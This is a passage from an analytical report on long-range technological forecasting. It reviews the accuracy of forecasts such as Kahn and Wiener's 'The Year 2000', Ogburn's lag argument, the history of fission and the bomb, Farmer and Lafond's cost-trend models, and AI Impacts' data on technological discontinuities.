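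Kahn and Wiener's projection allows for many discoveries because its trends include growing knowledge and faster innovation. But they explicitly excluded several events that new knowledge might cause, including cheap weapons of near-total destruction and new ideas or techniques that people would find psychologically upsetting. They also excluded major war, revolution, famine and depression. In this report's terms, they assumed a steady or rising rate of discovery together with continuity of knowledge.

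They filled in the projection to make a "standard world", with populations and incomes for groups of countries, and then wrote eight "canonical variations" on it. Two of these had more cooperation between nations, three had countries turning inward, and three had more disorder. Even the disorderly worlds contained no large war between the main powers.

The standard world's population forecasts were accurate, but its political ones were poor. It put China's population at 1.3 billion and India's at 1 billion, both within about 5 percent of the actual figures. It also included East Germany, Czechoslovakia and a Soviet Union of 350 million people, but none of these countries existed by 2000. Kahn and Wiener's best estimate for American output was near the top of a range that reached almost $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, but output grew a little more than threefold, to roughly $2,300 billion.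 They excluded 10 percent annual growth in China's economy as a surprise, yet official figures show it growing at close to that rate through the last two decades of the century. None of these errors came from failing to foresee a scientific discovery.

### The assumptions behind a forecast of 1962

A forecaster doesn't need a system as elaborate as Kahn and Wiener's to be explicit. Donald Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, looked ahead about twenty years at the effects of computers and automation, for which he coined the name in his title. He put his assumptions in a footnote on the opening page:

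1. International relations would arise from the same general conditions as in 1962.
2. Weapons industries would continue to support a major share of the American economy.
3. People would make and apply major discoveries in other technologies, including psychology and medicine.
4. Population growth and the spread of giant cities would continue on trend.
5. No major shift would take place in underlying social attitudes or in public and private goals.

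Michael assumed that major discoveries would occur, but he didn't say what they would be or use them in any calculation, so the assumption commits him to very little. Still, it makes clear to readers that his subject isn't the only thing that would change.

His social assumptions caused more trouble. He cited an estimate that the United States would gain 80 million people in twenty years, but it gained about 45 million because Americans began having fewer children. He also cited a projection that the labor force would grow by 20 percent. It grew by more than half, partly because far more married women took paid jobs, the kind of change in attitudes he had assumed would not happen.

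The assumption about attitudes also fits awkwardly with Michael's own conclusion that automation would challenge Americans' basic values. He can't have believed both without qualification, but the assumption makes sense as a forecasting device. If attitudes to work stay fixed while machines take over the work, the forecast shows how severe the conflict would become and therefore where attitudes would have to change.

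Michael's boldest forecast depended on an assumption he left out. He saw every reason to believe that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking about as well as most middle-level staff. No such machine was available in 1982. In a footnote he mentions discoveries in other technologies, but thinking machines required discoveries in computing itself, and he inferred those from programs that played checkers and learned to recognize shapes. A list of assumptions should cover the forecaster's own subject, because that is where an enthusiast is most likely to take future discoveries for granted.

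### How the hundred innovations turned out

Kahn and Wiener also listed one hundred technical innovations they thought likely by 2000. They considered the first twenty-five fairly clear examples of progress and the next twenty-five controversial, and they added fifty more partly to show how easy it was to fill such a list. Richard Albright had a panel score all one hundred for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half to have been good and timely. About 80 percent of those in computing and communications met that standard, but half or fewer did in each of the eight other fields, which included health, materials, defense and aerospace.

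Working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined Albright's results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Eight experts had independently rated each item from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for one that had not yet come true, 4 for a wrong one, and 5 for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent of the items passed.

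Averaging makes this an odd test, because an item can fail when seven of the eight judges think it has happened (seven 2s and a 3 average 2.125) and pass when only half of them do (four 1s and four 3s average exactly 2). Muehlhauser noted that averaging ratings of this kind is technically improper but guessed that it made little difference overall. The vague wording of some items is a larger problem. The judges largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but nobody can say exactly what would count as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

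The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. In 1967, these mainly required existing technologies to spread and improve. Five years earlier, Michael had counted 524 computers in use by the United States government and described a clothing chain that tracked its stock by computer. The worst-rated items included human hibernation for short and long periods, which nobody had achieved. So Kahn and Wiener may have done well in computing partly because their forecasts were close to a fixed-knowledge baseline. Albright suggested another explanation, that Moore's law made the field unusually predictable. The two explanations are compatible, since steadily falling component costs help existing uses spread.

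The use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation was also among the worst-rated items. It needed no new discovery, since the United States had already blasted a large test crater in Nevada in 1962. The governments and companies that might have used the method eventually gave it up, so this forecast failed for the reason Orlans had given.

How badly Kahn and Wiener did depends on how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing a great likelihood of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered two readings:

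- They expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. With about 45 successes they would have been hugely overconfident, and worse than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they claim 90 percent confidence.
- They thought that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a great likelihood, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. Even at the bottom of both ranges they should have expected about 58 successes, so they would still have been overconfident, but less so.

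Muehlhauser favored the stronger reading because of a second list in the book, of twenty-five "less likely" possibilities on which Kahn and Wiener would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each item on the main list must have been above 83 percent. This is a strict reading of "less likely", because authors can call one group less likely than another even when the groups overlap. The article in Daedalus supports Muehlhauser somewhat, since it describes the hundred items as areas in which innovation will "almost certainly" occur. But innovation in an area is easier to achieve than the specific result named. For example, there was plenty of innovation in weight control before 2000, whether or not it gave people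 "relatively effective" control of their weight.

Kahn and Wiener seem likely to have been overconfident on either reading, though how overconfident is uncertain. Muehlhauser also pointed out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have.

### Trends and expert opinion

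A single book is a small sample. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins of the consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology scored forecasts from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000. The historian George Wise had scored older American predictions in a similar way. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study and chose the documents by its own criteria of analytical rigor and relevance to its work. They included *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports.

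Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts of events at least ten years away and found 761 of them specific enough to assess. Researchers then tried to establish whether and when each event had happened, normally from at least two independent sources, and managed this for 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened no more than 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 percent) succeeded.

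| Method | Successes | Forecasts verified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The table omits two smaller groups. All seven forecasts made by a mixture of methods succeeded, but they came from one report on agriculture. Only one of the eight forecasts that relied on analyzing other sources succeeded. *The Year 2000*, which Mullins classed under games and scenarios, had 12 successes out of 32 forecasts.

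Mullins concluded that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than forecasts based on expert opinion, and that every method beat an uninformed guess. The comparison with experts is much weaker than it looks from the percentages, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, the 1964 RAND study that the Commission had discussed. Some of its forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed, such as light rocket weapons for soldiers, and the researchers assessing them wondered whether they had misunderstood them. A low score for this study is evidence about one group of experts and the questions RAND asked them.

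The lead of quantitative trends also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes out of 28. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to 19 out of 52, or 37 percent, about the same as for models. The documents also covered different subjects. The United Nations used trends to project the growth of cities, and demographic forecasts did well overall, with 41 percent succeeding. Economic forecasts did worst, at about 18 percent, and more than half of those came from scenarios. A fair comparison would need several methods applied to the same questions, which these documents don't provide.

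Mullins found that accuracy did not decline as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty, and 36 percent beyond twenty. This is partly a result of the scoring. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000 could be almost ten years out in either direction and still succeed, whereas a ten-year forecast had to come within three. A fixed three-year margin would probably have lowered the success rate of the longer-range forecasts. The team also left out more than three hundred forecasts that it lacked the time or information to verify, and those may have been harder to get right.

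These figures are a modest reason to prefer a measured trend to a panel's list of expected inventions. They can't show which baseline is best, because Mullins classified the forecasts by method and did not record what each forecaster assumed about future knowledge.

### The objection that planners learn to ignore shocks

*Limitations of surprise-free thinking*, an unsigned entry in the Union of International Associations' encyclopedia of world problems, criticizes the whole approach. It treats a society as a kind of equilibrium in which a small disturbance can sometimes produce a very large and irreversible change. Analysts lack good methods for dealing with such changes, so they usually assume that shocks either don't matter or average out over a long enough period. As a result, they neglect many events that are not especially improbable.

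A long-term projection can average out small chance variations, but not events with lasting effects. If a company's sales rise or fall a few percent each year by chance, many of the deviations will cancel over thirty years, and a smooth line is a reasonable summary. But if the government bans the product in the tenth year, later good luck won't cancel the ban.

Kahn and Wiener didn't expect their surprise-free projection to come true, because they thought any thirty-three-year period without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising. They offered it to skeptical readers mainly as a "norm for comparison and disagreement". China's rise shows how this can work. Because they had written that 10 percent growth was outside the projection, a reader in 1990 could see which assumption had failed and start to work out what else would change.

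This answers the logical objection but not the practical one, that planners may get used to the baseline and stop making the comparison. The eight variations make this more likely, because someone who has read a standard world and eight alternatives may feel prepared for nearly anything, even though all nine exclude a major war and stay close to the same trends. The demographers' high and low series had the same weakness. It would have helped if one or two variations had broken the projection's rules, for example with a depression or a disruptive discovery, even if Kahn and Wiener had thought each one improbable.

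The UIA entry describes surprise-free forecasts as necessary, but adds a counter-claim that people can prepare for the unexpected without planning for specific surprises. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist on the Commission, had expected a great deal of explosive and unpredictable change, and thought that a less tightly integrated political system might adapt to it better than one that looked more efficient. A planner can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by comparing how much each plan would cost to reverse. The surprise-free projection is still useful because it shows what the planner would give up by choosing the more flexible plan if no shock came.

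### Writing the assumption down

Suppose a health ministry in 2026 wants to know how many operating theaters it will need for heart surgery in 2045. It could write down its assumption about future knowledge as follows.

1. **State the question, the date and the decision.** The ministry must decide this year whether to build six new theaters, which will take five years to finish and last for forty.
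2. **List the relations on which the answer rests.** The need for theaters depends on the number of older people, the share of them who develop heart disease, and the share of those patients whom doctors treat by surgery.
3. **Write beside each relation what kind of discovery would break it.** A drug that prevented arteries from clogging would break the link between age and heart disease. A better way to repair the heart through a blood vessel would reduce the share of patients who need surgery. One line should stay open for discoveries that nobody has thought of.
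4. **Choose a baseline and give the reason.** Existing treatments may be enough for the first ten years, because a new drug needs time for trials and approval. For the later years the ministry might assume that the share of patients treated by surgery will continue to change at its past rate.
5. **Mark each assumption as a belief or a device.** If the ministry believes that no preventive drug will arrive by 2045, it should give a probability and its evidence. If it has only set the possibility aside to make the sum manageable, it should say so.
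6. **Repeat the calculation with a different baseline.** If the ministry needs six theaters on one baseline and two on another, the decision depends on an assumption about discovery, and it may be better to build two now and keep the land for the rest.
7. **Name a warning sign, a date and a person.** Someone should check in 2030, for example, whether any preventive drug has reached large trials, and should have the authority to reopen the plan.

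War and deliberate destruction need a separate entry. The ministry's final statement can be short: "We assume that until 2036 doctors will use only treatments that exist today, and that after 2036 the share of heart patients who have surgery will continue to fall at the rate of the last ten years. This forecast leaves out a possible preventive drug, but we do not claim that such a drug is unlikely. If one succeeds in large trials, the forecast will no longer apply."

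## Checking how fast a discovery can change society

The health ministry relied on existing treatments for the first ten years of its forecast because a new drug takes time to reach patients. Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to society in general. If discoveries always take decades to have much effect, a forecaster looking twenty years ahead can ignore the ones nobody has made yet.

Checking how fast a discovery can change society is the best practical defense of continuity of knowledge. Popper's argument doesn't count against this defense, since nobody has to predict a discovery. The defense depends on the **lag**, the time between a discovery and its first large effect on society, and researchers can measure past lags.

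### Ogburn's quarter of a century

William Ogburn, who had compiled the 1922 list of duplicate inventions with Dorothy Thomas, made this argument to the United States government. He directed the research for the National Resources Committee's 1937 report, *Technological Trends and National Policy, Including the Social Implications of New Inventions*. The report was 450,000 words long, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

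In *Innovation Without the Word*, a study of Ogburn's work, Godin (2010) quotes Ogburn's main claim that an invention needs "a quarter of a century more or less" before people have perfected it and put it into wide use. Ogburn concluded that planners could therefore anticipate its results some years ahead. In another paper, he wrote that most of the inventions that would influence American institutions during the next generation already existed. He wanted governments to use this time to prepare. American states had been slow to adopt compensation for injured workers after factories installed fast steel machines, and he thought a permanent board watching new inventions could prevent such delays.

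Ogburn had some measurements behind him. In 1933 he and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan had found that the most important inventions took fifteen to fifty years, with an average of thirty-three. The 1937 report had averages for nineteen inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, which a vote had selected as the most useful. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper account of the report, gives the intervals:

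| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| First working model or patent to first practical use | 24 years |
| First practical use to commercial success | 14 years |
| Commercial success to important use | 12 years |

These add up to fifty years, twice the quarter century in Ogburn's main claim. Part of the difference probably comes from which start and end points he and Gilfillan chose. Almost any invention looks slow when the count starts at the first idea. Gilfillan also found that it took an average of 176 years to get from the first idea to the first working model.

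The committee's examples fit the argument well. It wished that in 1900 the government had foreseen the telephone, the automobile, the airplane, the motion picture, rayon and radio. All but the airplane already existed in some working form, so a forecaster who ignored everything not yet invented would have missed only one of the six. But the committee chose these examples in hindsight, and all six could change little until large numbers of people bought or used them.

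### The thirteen inventions

The committee singled out thirteen inventions for immediate study. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists them as the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial cotton and wool made from cellulose, synthetic fiber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, automobile trailers, gasoline from coal, steep-flight aircraft such as helicopters, and crops grown in tanks of nutrient solution. The newspaper account lists synthetic rubber instead of synthetic fiber. Rubber is more likely to be correct, because the list already includes artificial cotton and wool.

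The committee's best forecast was about the mechanical cotton picker. It asked whether surplus labor from the South would flood the northern and western cities, and warned that the effect on Black workers might be catastrophic. Machines picked about 6 percent of American cotton in 1949 and nearly all of it twenty years later. Roughly five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. The picker was only one cause, since many left for wartime factory jobs before the machines arrived. But the committee identified a real connection between the machine and migration early enough for governments to act on it.

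Television also spread about as fast as the committee expected, reaching 9 percent of American homes by 1950 and nearly 90 percent by 1960. The committee was more cautious about air conditioning, which it thought "may or may not" affect southern cities and bring factories to warmer regions within a generation. Southern cities did grow enormously, but no outcome could have proved that sentence wrong. Other forecasts did poorly. Americans never ran many cars on gasoline from coal, few farmers grew crops in tanks, and most offices had no fax machine until the 1980s.

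Ogburn's committee did not include nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics or jet engines among the thirteen it picked for urgent study. Writers on forecasting often say that the committee missed all four, but that is less certain, since a contributor may have mentioned one in passing somewhere in the 450,000-word report.

Radar, penicillin and the jet engine all existed by July 1937, in at least an early form. British researchers detected an aircraft by reflected radio waves in February 1935, and the United States Navy's laboratory did so with radio pulses in 1936. Alexander Fleming published his observations on penicillin in 1929. Frank Whittle ran a jet engine on a test bench in April 1937. Ogburn was therefore right that these important inventions already existed, but this didn't much help anyone who didn't know which ones to watch. Radar was secret, so a public committee could hardly have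 listed it.

These inventions also took effect much faster than Ogburn's average of a quarter century. Jet fighters were in combat by the summer of 1944, but a planner who had heard about Whittle's engine and relied on that average would have expected it to matter around 1962.

According to Tesla Universe's *In the Realm of Science*, a newspaper article from August 1937, the report by Ogburn's committee emphasized forecasters' past failures and gave radio broadcasting as an outstanding oversight. Broadcasting is a difficult case for the lag argument because radio's largest social effect came from a new use of existing equipment, and that use spread within a decade in peacetime. Radio was about twenty-five years old in 1920, when regular commercial broadcasting began in the United States, and by 1930 about 40 percent of American families owned a set.

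The chemist John Meurig Thomas (2014), in *Foresight, Unpredictability & Chance in Chemistry & Cognate Subjects*, used the 1937 report to support a remark by the Nobel laureate John Kendrew that even expert scientists usually can't predict their own fields more than three years ahead. The cotton picker example suggests that people can predict the social effects of a known machine further ahead than that. Kendrew may have been about right for discoveries, since fission was discovered seventeen months after the report.

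### Nuclear energy before fission

By then, people had long expected atomic energy. In 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change released at least twenty thousand times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. Soddy told an audience of military engineers in 1904 that whoever learned to control this energy would possess a weapon that could destroy the earth. He later wrote a popular book about radium, and H. G. Wells dedicated his 1914 novel about atomic bombs to it.

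In the novel, a scientist releases the energy of the atom in 1933, but technical difficulties prevent any striking use of it for another twenty years. Wells's date was within six years of the actual discovery of fission. His twenty-year lag was about the length that Ogburn would later recommend, but three times as long as the real one.

Atomic energy remained a familiar subject between the wars. Sunday Magazine's *Science Man's Destroyer* reprints part of a 1924 New York Times Magazine article in which Eugene Bagger discussed the disasters that might follow its release. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane doubted in the same period that nuclear power would be viable, according to Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. Winston Churchill was more exact in his 1931 essay *Fifty Years Hence*, available online from Teaching American History. He said scientists had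 no doubt that the energy existed and lacked only the match to light the fire. His example was the fusion of hydrogen into helium, whereas the first atomic bombs used fission.

In September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", in the version given in The Irish Times' *Future imperfect*. Rees (2014), in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, cited the remark as evidence that scientists have a rotten record as forecasters. But Rutherford had good reasons for it. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms at his laboratory by firing protons at them. A proton that hit its target released more than thirty times the energy it had carried, but only about one in a hundred million hit, so the experimenters put in about three million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was right about this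 method, but he mistakenly treated its failure as evidence against methods nobody had found yet.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in London and started looking for a way around the difficulty. According to the notes in *Existential risks*, he found one the next morning, though that account may be too neat. His idea was to use neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After eighty doublings, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms would be split, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. With fast neutrons, this takes less than a millionth of a second.

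Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work and spent years investigating the wrong ones. The public could still read about the goal. In April 1937, three months before Ogburn's report came out, Science News carried the headline *May Yet Tap Atom's Energy, Yale Scientist Declares* (1937).

Forecasters in July 1937 could therefore know the goal, but they could not know that a neutron could split uranium and release more neutrons. Without that fact, nobody had a good reason to expect a bomb in 1945 rather than in 1990 or never.

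### From fission to the bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what it meant, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in February 1939. Physicists soon confirmed that fission released extra neutrons, but they still disagreed about what would follow. Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and Szilard recalled that he meant about 10 percent.

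Roosevelt received a dossier on the subject, with a letter from Albert Einstein, in October 1939, a month after war began in Europe. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only a kilogram or so of one rare kind of uranium, instead of tons of ordinary uranium. Their figure was too low, but it persuaded the British government that a bomb small enough for an airplane was possible. Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another on August 6, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

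A forecaster needs to count from the point at which someone could show that a particular method would work, which for the bomb was early 1939. A defender of Ogburn could argue for an earlier start. Hiroshima came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea and forty-two years after the calculation of 1903, and forty-two years is comfortably within Ogburn's range. But if the count starts in 1903, the "existing invention" in 1937 was only the knowledge that atoms contain energy. Scientists always know of many such possibilities, and most of them lead nowhere for decades, so counting from 1903 would preserve Ogburn's average but make his argument nearly useless.

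### Why some lags are short

The same choice of starting point affects every comparison of lags. The lags below run from a decisive discovery or working demonstration to an effect that a social forecaster would have regretted leaving out.

| Case | Start | Large effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Detection of an aircraft, 1935 | Air defense of Britain, 1940 | 5 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Fission, December 1938 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Just under 7 years |
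| Jet engine | Whittle's test, 1937 | Jet fighters in combat, 1944 | 7 years |
| Penicillin | Fleming's observation, 1928 | Routine treatment of Allied wounded, 1944 | 16 years |
| Laser | First working laser, 1960 | First transatlantic telephone cable using laser light, 1988 | 28 years |
| Nuclear power | Fission, December 1938 | A tenth of American electricity, about 1980 | About 41 years |
| Electric supply | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | Half of American homes, mid-1920s | About 43 years |

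Some of these endpoints are debatable. For example, supermarkets began scanning barcodes with lasers in 1974, and counting that as the laser's first large effect would halve its lag.

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power started from the same discovery, so the physics of fission can't explain the difference in how fast they changed society. The bomb required one government to make a few devices work once, without having to sell them, make them cheap or keep them running for thirty years. For nuclear power to matter, many companies had to decide that a reactor was a better purchase than another coal plant, and then build dozens of them. *Myth Buster*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, shows that some early newspaper coverage of fission already presented it as a possible competitor to coal. The article argues that people would have developed atomic energy without the wartime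 project. That may be true, but they could still have taken much longer to do it.

Electrification was slow for a similar reason. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. A factory built around a steam engine had shafts and belts running through the whole building, and its owner gained little by replacing only the engine. Owners gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, but they often had to wait until the old building wore out to do this.

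Money shortened the lag for the bomb by letting people do at the same time what they would normally have done in sequence. In 1942 the American project's leaders had five possible ways of producing the material for a bomb. They pursued several at once rather than testing them one by one, and they began building some of the factories before anyone knew whether the methods would work. The project employed more than a hundred thousand people at its peak and cost about two billion dollars, most of which went into producing a small amount of uranium and plutonium.

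War gave a reason to spend so much, but it doesn't shorten lags by itself. Germany was also at war, and its scientists had discovered fission, but its army lost interest in 1942 after concluding that a bomb would come too late to affect the outcome. The German project never built a working reactor. War did speed up the production of synthetic rubber, which Ogburn's committee had listed. After Japan captured most of the plantations that supplied the United States, American production rose from under ten thousand tons in 1941 to more than seven hundred thousand in 1944.

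Peacetime lags can be short too, if people already own the equipment. Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were using them to look at broken bones within weeks, because many physics laboratories already had the right kind of glass tube. Software can likewise spread over computers and phones people already own, which is one reason to be careful about applying old averages to AI. Rees gave the more worrying example of biotechnology, which he expected millions of people to be able to misuse one day, whereas the hydrogen bomb is hard to make in secret. Much of the seven years it took to develop the atomic bomb went into building factories that a biologist would not need.

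### Comparing the forecast with the shortest lag

The average of the seven lags in the table is about twenty-one years, but new discoveries can still matter to a twenty-year forecast. Three of the seven lags were seven years or less, and any of those three discoveries would have made a military forecast wrong. The seven cases are not a random sample, so their average may not hold for other discoveries, but any other average would also obscure the fast cases. Ogburn's nineteen inventions had a further bias, since they were unlikely to include a weapon that a government had rushed into service. People had voted for them as useful, and all had entered use before the First World War.

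The lag argument is safe only if the forecast ends before even a fast discovery could have its effect. A forecaster can check this with one subtraction:

*years exposed to new discoveries = length of forecast − shortest plausible lag*

A forecast made in 1937 about 1960 covers twenty-three years. Subtracting Ogburn's quarter century gives minus two, so no discovery made after 1937 should have mattered. But a forecaster in 1937 already had evidence of much shorter lags. In 1909, Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. A factory was using it by 1913, and by 1915 it was helping to supply the German army with explosives after a British blockade cut off imported nitrates. Subtracting that six-year lag instead gives seventeen years, so any discovery before 1954, such as fission in 1938, might have upset the forecast.

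The subtraction gives the number of years during which the forecaster has to consider such a discovery. The forecaster needs a separate estimate of how likely the discovery was.

The shortest plausible lag between a discovery and its social effects depends on what is being forecast. For military affairs, forecasters should estimate it from weapons and emergency programs. For housing it can be much longer, because people replace houses slowly whatever anyone invents. Forecasters should find the fastest comparable example and then ask whether a future discovery could take effect faster. It might if a single government or company could produce the effect alone, if the necessary equipment already exists, or if someone would pay almost anything to save a year.

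How quickly a medical discovery reaches patients depends on funding, earlier research and how long trials take. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine in December. Governments paid for doses before they knew the vaccines would work, researchers had been developing the underlying methods for decades, and so many people were catching the disease that trials produced an answer within months. Drugs to prevent heart disease have few of these advantages, because researchers have to wait years to see whether fewer patients have heart attacks. The first statin on the American market was isolated in 1978 and approved in 1987. A later group of cholesterol drugs took twelve years from the 2003 discovery of the relevant gene's role to approval.

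The ministry's ten years is therefore close to the shortest lag in its field, and it is a reasonable figure for drugs that nobody has discovered yet. But the ministry also assumed that doctors would use only existing treatments until 2036. A preventive drug already in large trials in 2026 could reach patients before 2030, just as Whittle's engine was closer to use than the average lag suggested. The ministry needs to list the drugs now in trials and allow for them from the start. Its forecast also covers nineteen years, to 2045, so drugs discovered in the first nine could reach patients before it ends.

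## Estimating the chance of a discovery that upsets the forecast

If a discovery takes six years to have social effects, a discovery made at any time in the seventeen years after 1937 could have upset that year's forecast about 1960. How much this should have worried the forecaster depends on how often such discoveries happen. If one comes every thousand years, forecasters can ignore the danger, but if one comes every ten years, a long forecast is hardly worth making.

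The evidence for an estimate depends on what the forecaster can already describe. If the forecast extends a trend, such as the falling price of a product, the forecaster can use records of how far similar trends have departed from their earlier course. If people can name a goal that nobody has reached, the forecaster can count the years of failure and ask experts. For a discovery that nobody has named, the forecaster has little evidence except how often such surprises have happened before.

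### A trend that may bend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far the costs of technologies depart from their past trends. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. In this model, a product's cost falls by an average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost, so the shocks accumulate. Most earlier researchers had fitted a line through the data and treated each year's departure from it as temporary.

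Suppose a forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends the average for *T* years. If *s* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of a yearly shock, then approximately

*variance of the forecast error = s² × (T + T²/m)*

The *T* in the brackets comes from future shocks, one for each year of the forecast. The *T²/m* comes from not knowing the true average change. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *s²/m*, and extending it over *T* years multiplies its error by *T* and its variance by *T²*.

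With yearly shocks of 0.1 (about 10 percent), a ten-year forecast and twenty years of data, the variance is 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.39, or a factor of about 1.5 either way. If the trend leads to a cost of $40 in ten years, the actual cost should fall between $27 and $59 about two times in three.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on past data. They started with 66 technologies, most of them chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they picked a past year, used only the previous five yearly changes in cost, and forecast the cost up to twenty years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

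The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This could be explained if shocks tend to persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress makes another more likely. When Farmer and Lafond added this to the model, it matched the errors well. In the example above, the change raises the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7, to about 0.52, and widens the range to between $24 and $67. The simple formula is useful for understanding where errors come from, but a forecaster should use the wider range.

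Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected model to solar panels, whose price had been falling about 10 percent a year. Continuing the trend from 2013 to 2030 would lower the logarithm of the price by 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.03. They therefore estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 factories were selling panels for about ten cents a watt, less than a third of the trend-line price but still within the model's 95 percent range.

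Farmer and Lafond did worse with a rough extrapolation of solar power use, which suggested that solar would supply 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and that they had no good error estimates for production.

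Their test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. They decided which technologies were improving by looking at the whole record, including years their imaginary forecasters could not have seen. Nuclear electricity was among the thirteen they dropped, because its cost had risen, but a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave it out. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

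Checking the forecast against a second kind of curve adds little evidence that it is right, even if the two agree. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts that extended past cost trends over time. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

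### Jumps above the trend

All these tests concern the cost of a product that already exists. The price of TNT up to 1944 would not have helped forecast the atomic bomb, which gets its energy from nuclear fission rather than a chemical reaction. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, collected cases of this kind to see how often a technology advances much faster than its past trend.

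A **discontinuity** is a jump in some measure of technology far above what its past trend implied. AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a speed record had been rising by one mile an hour each year and then rose by thirty in one year, the jump would be twenty-nine years. The researchers called a jump large if it was more than a hundred years, and robust if no reasonable reading of the earlier trend could account for it.

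Researchers checked 38 measures of technological progress and found 88 jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Fourteen of these jumps were both large and robust, and they occurred in 12 of the 38 measures, or about a third. But the researchers had picked measures that looked likely to contain jumps, so they offered the result only as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends. Many of the trends also covered centuries, so the chance of a jump in a given measure in the next twenty years is much lower than a third.

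Ten events caused the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, described them:

- an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, all far larger than anything of their kind before them
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nonstop transatlantic flight
- a German gun of the First World War that fired shells to a record height
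- nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

Nuclear weapons made the largest of these jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts put the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace, assuming that explosives had been improving by a steady percentage. If they had been improving by a steady amount, the jump would be about three million years. The choice of curve can also shrink a jump. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time on the usual assumption, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if ship sizes were following a curve that rose ever more steeply.

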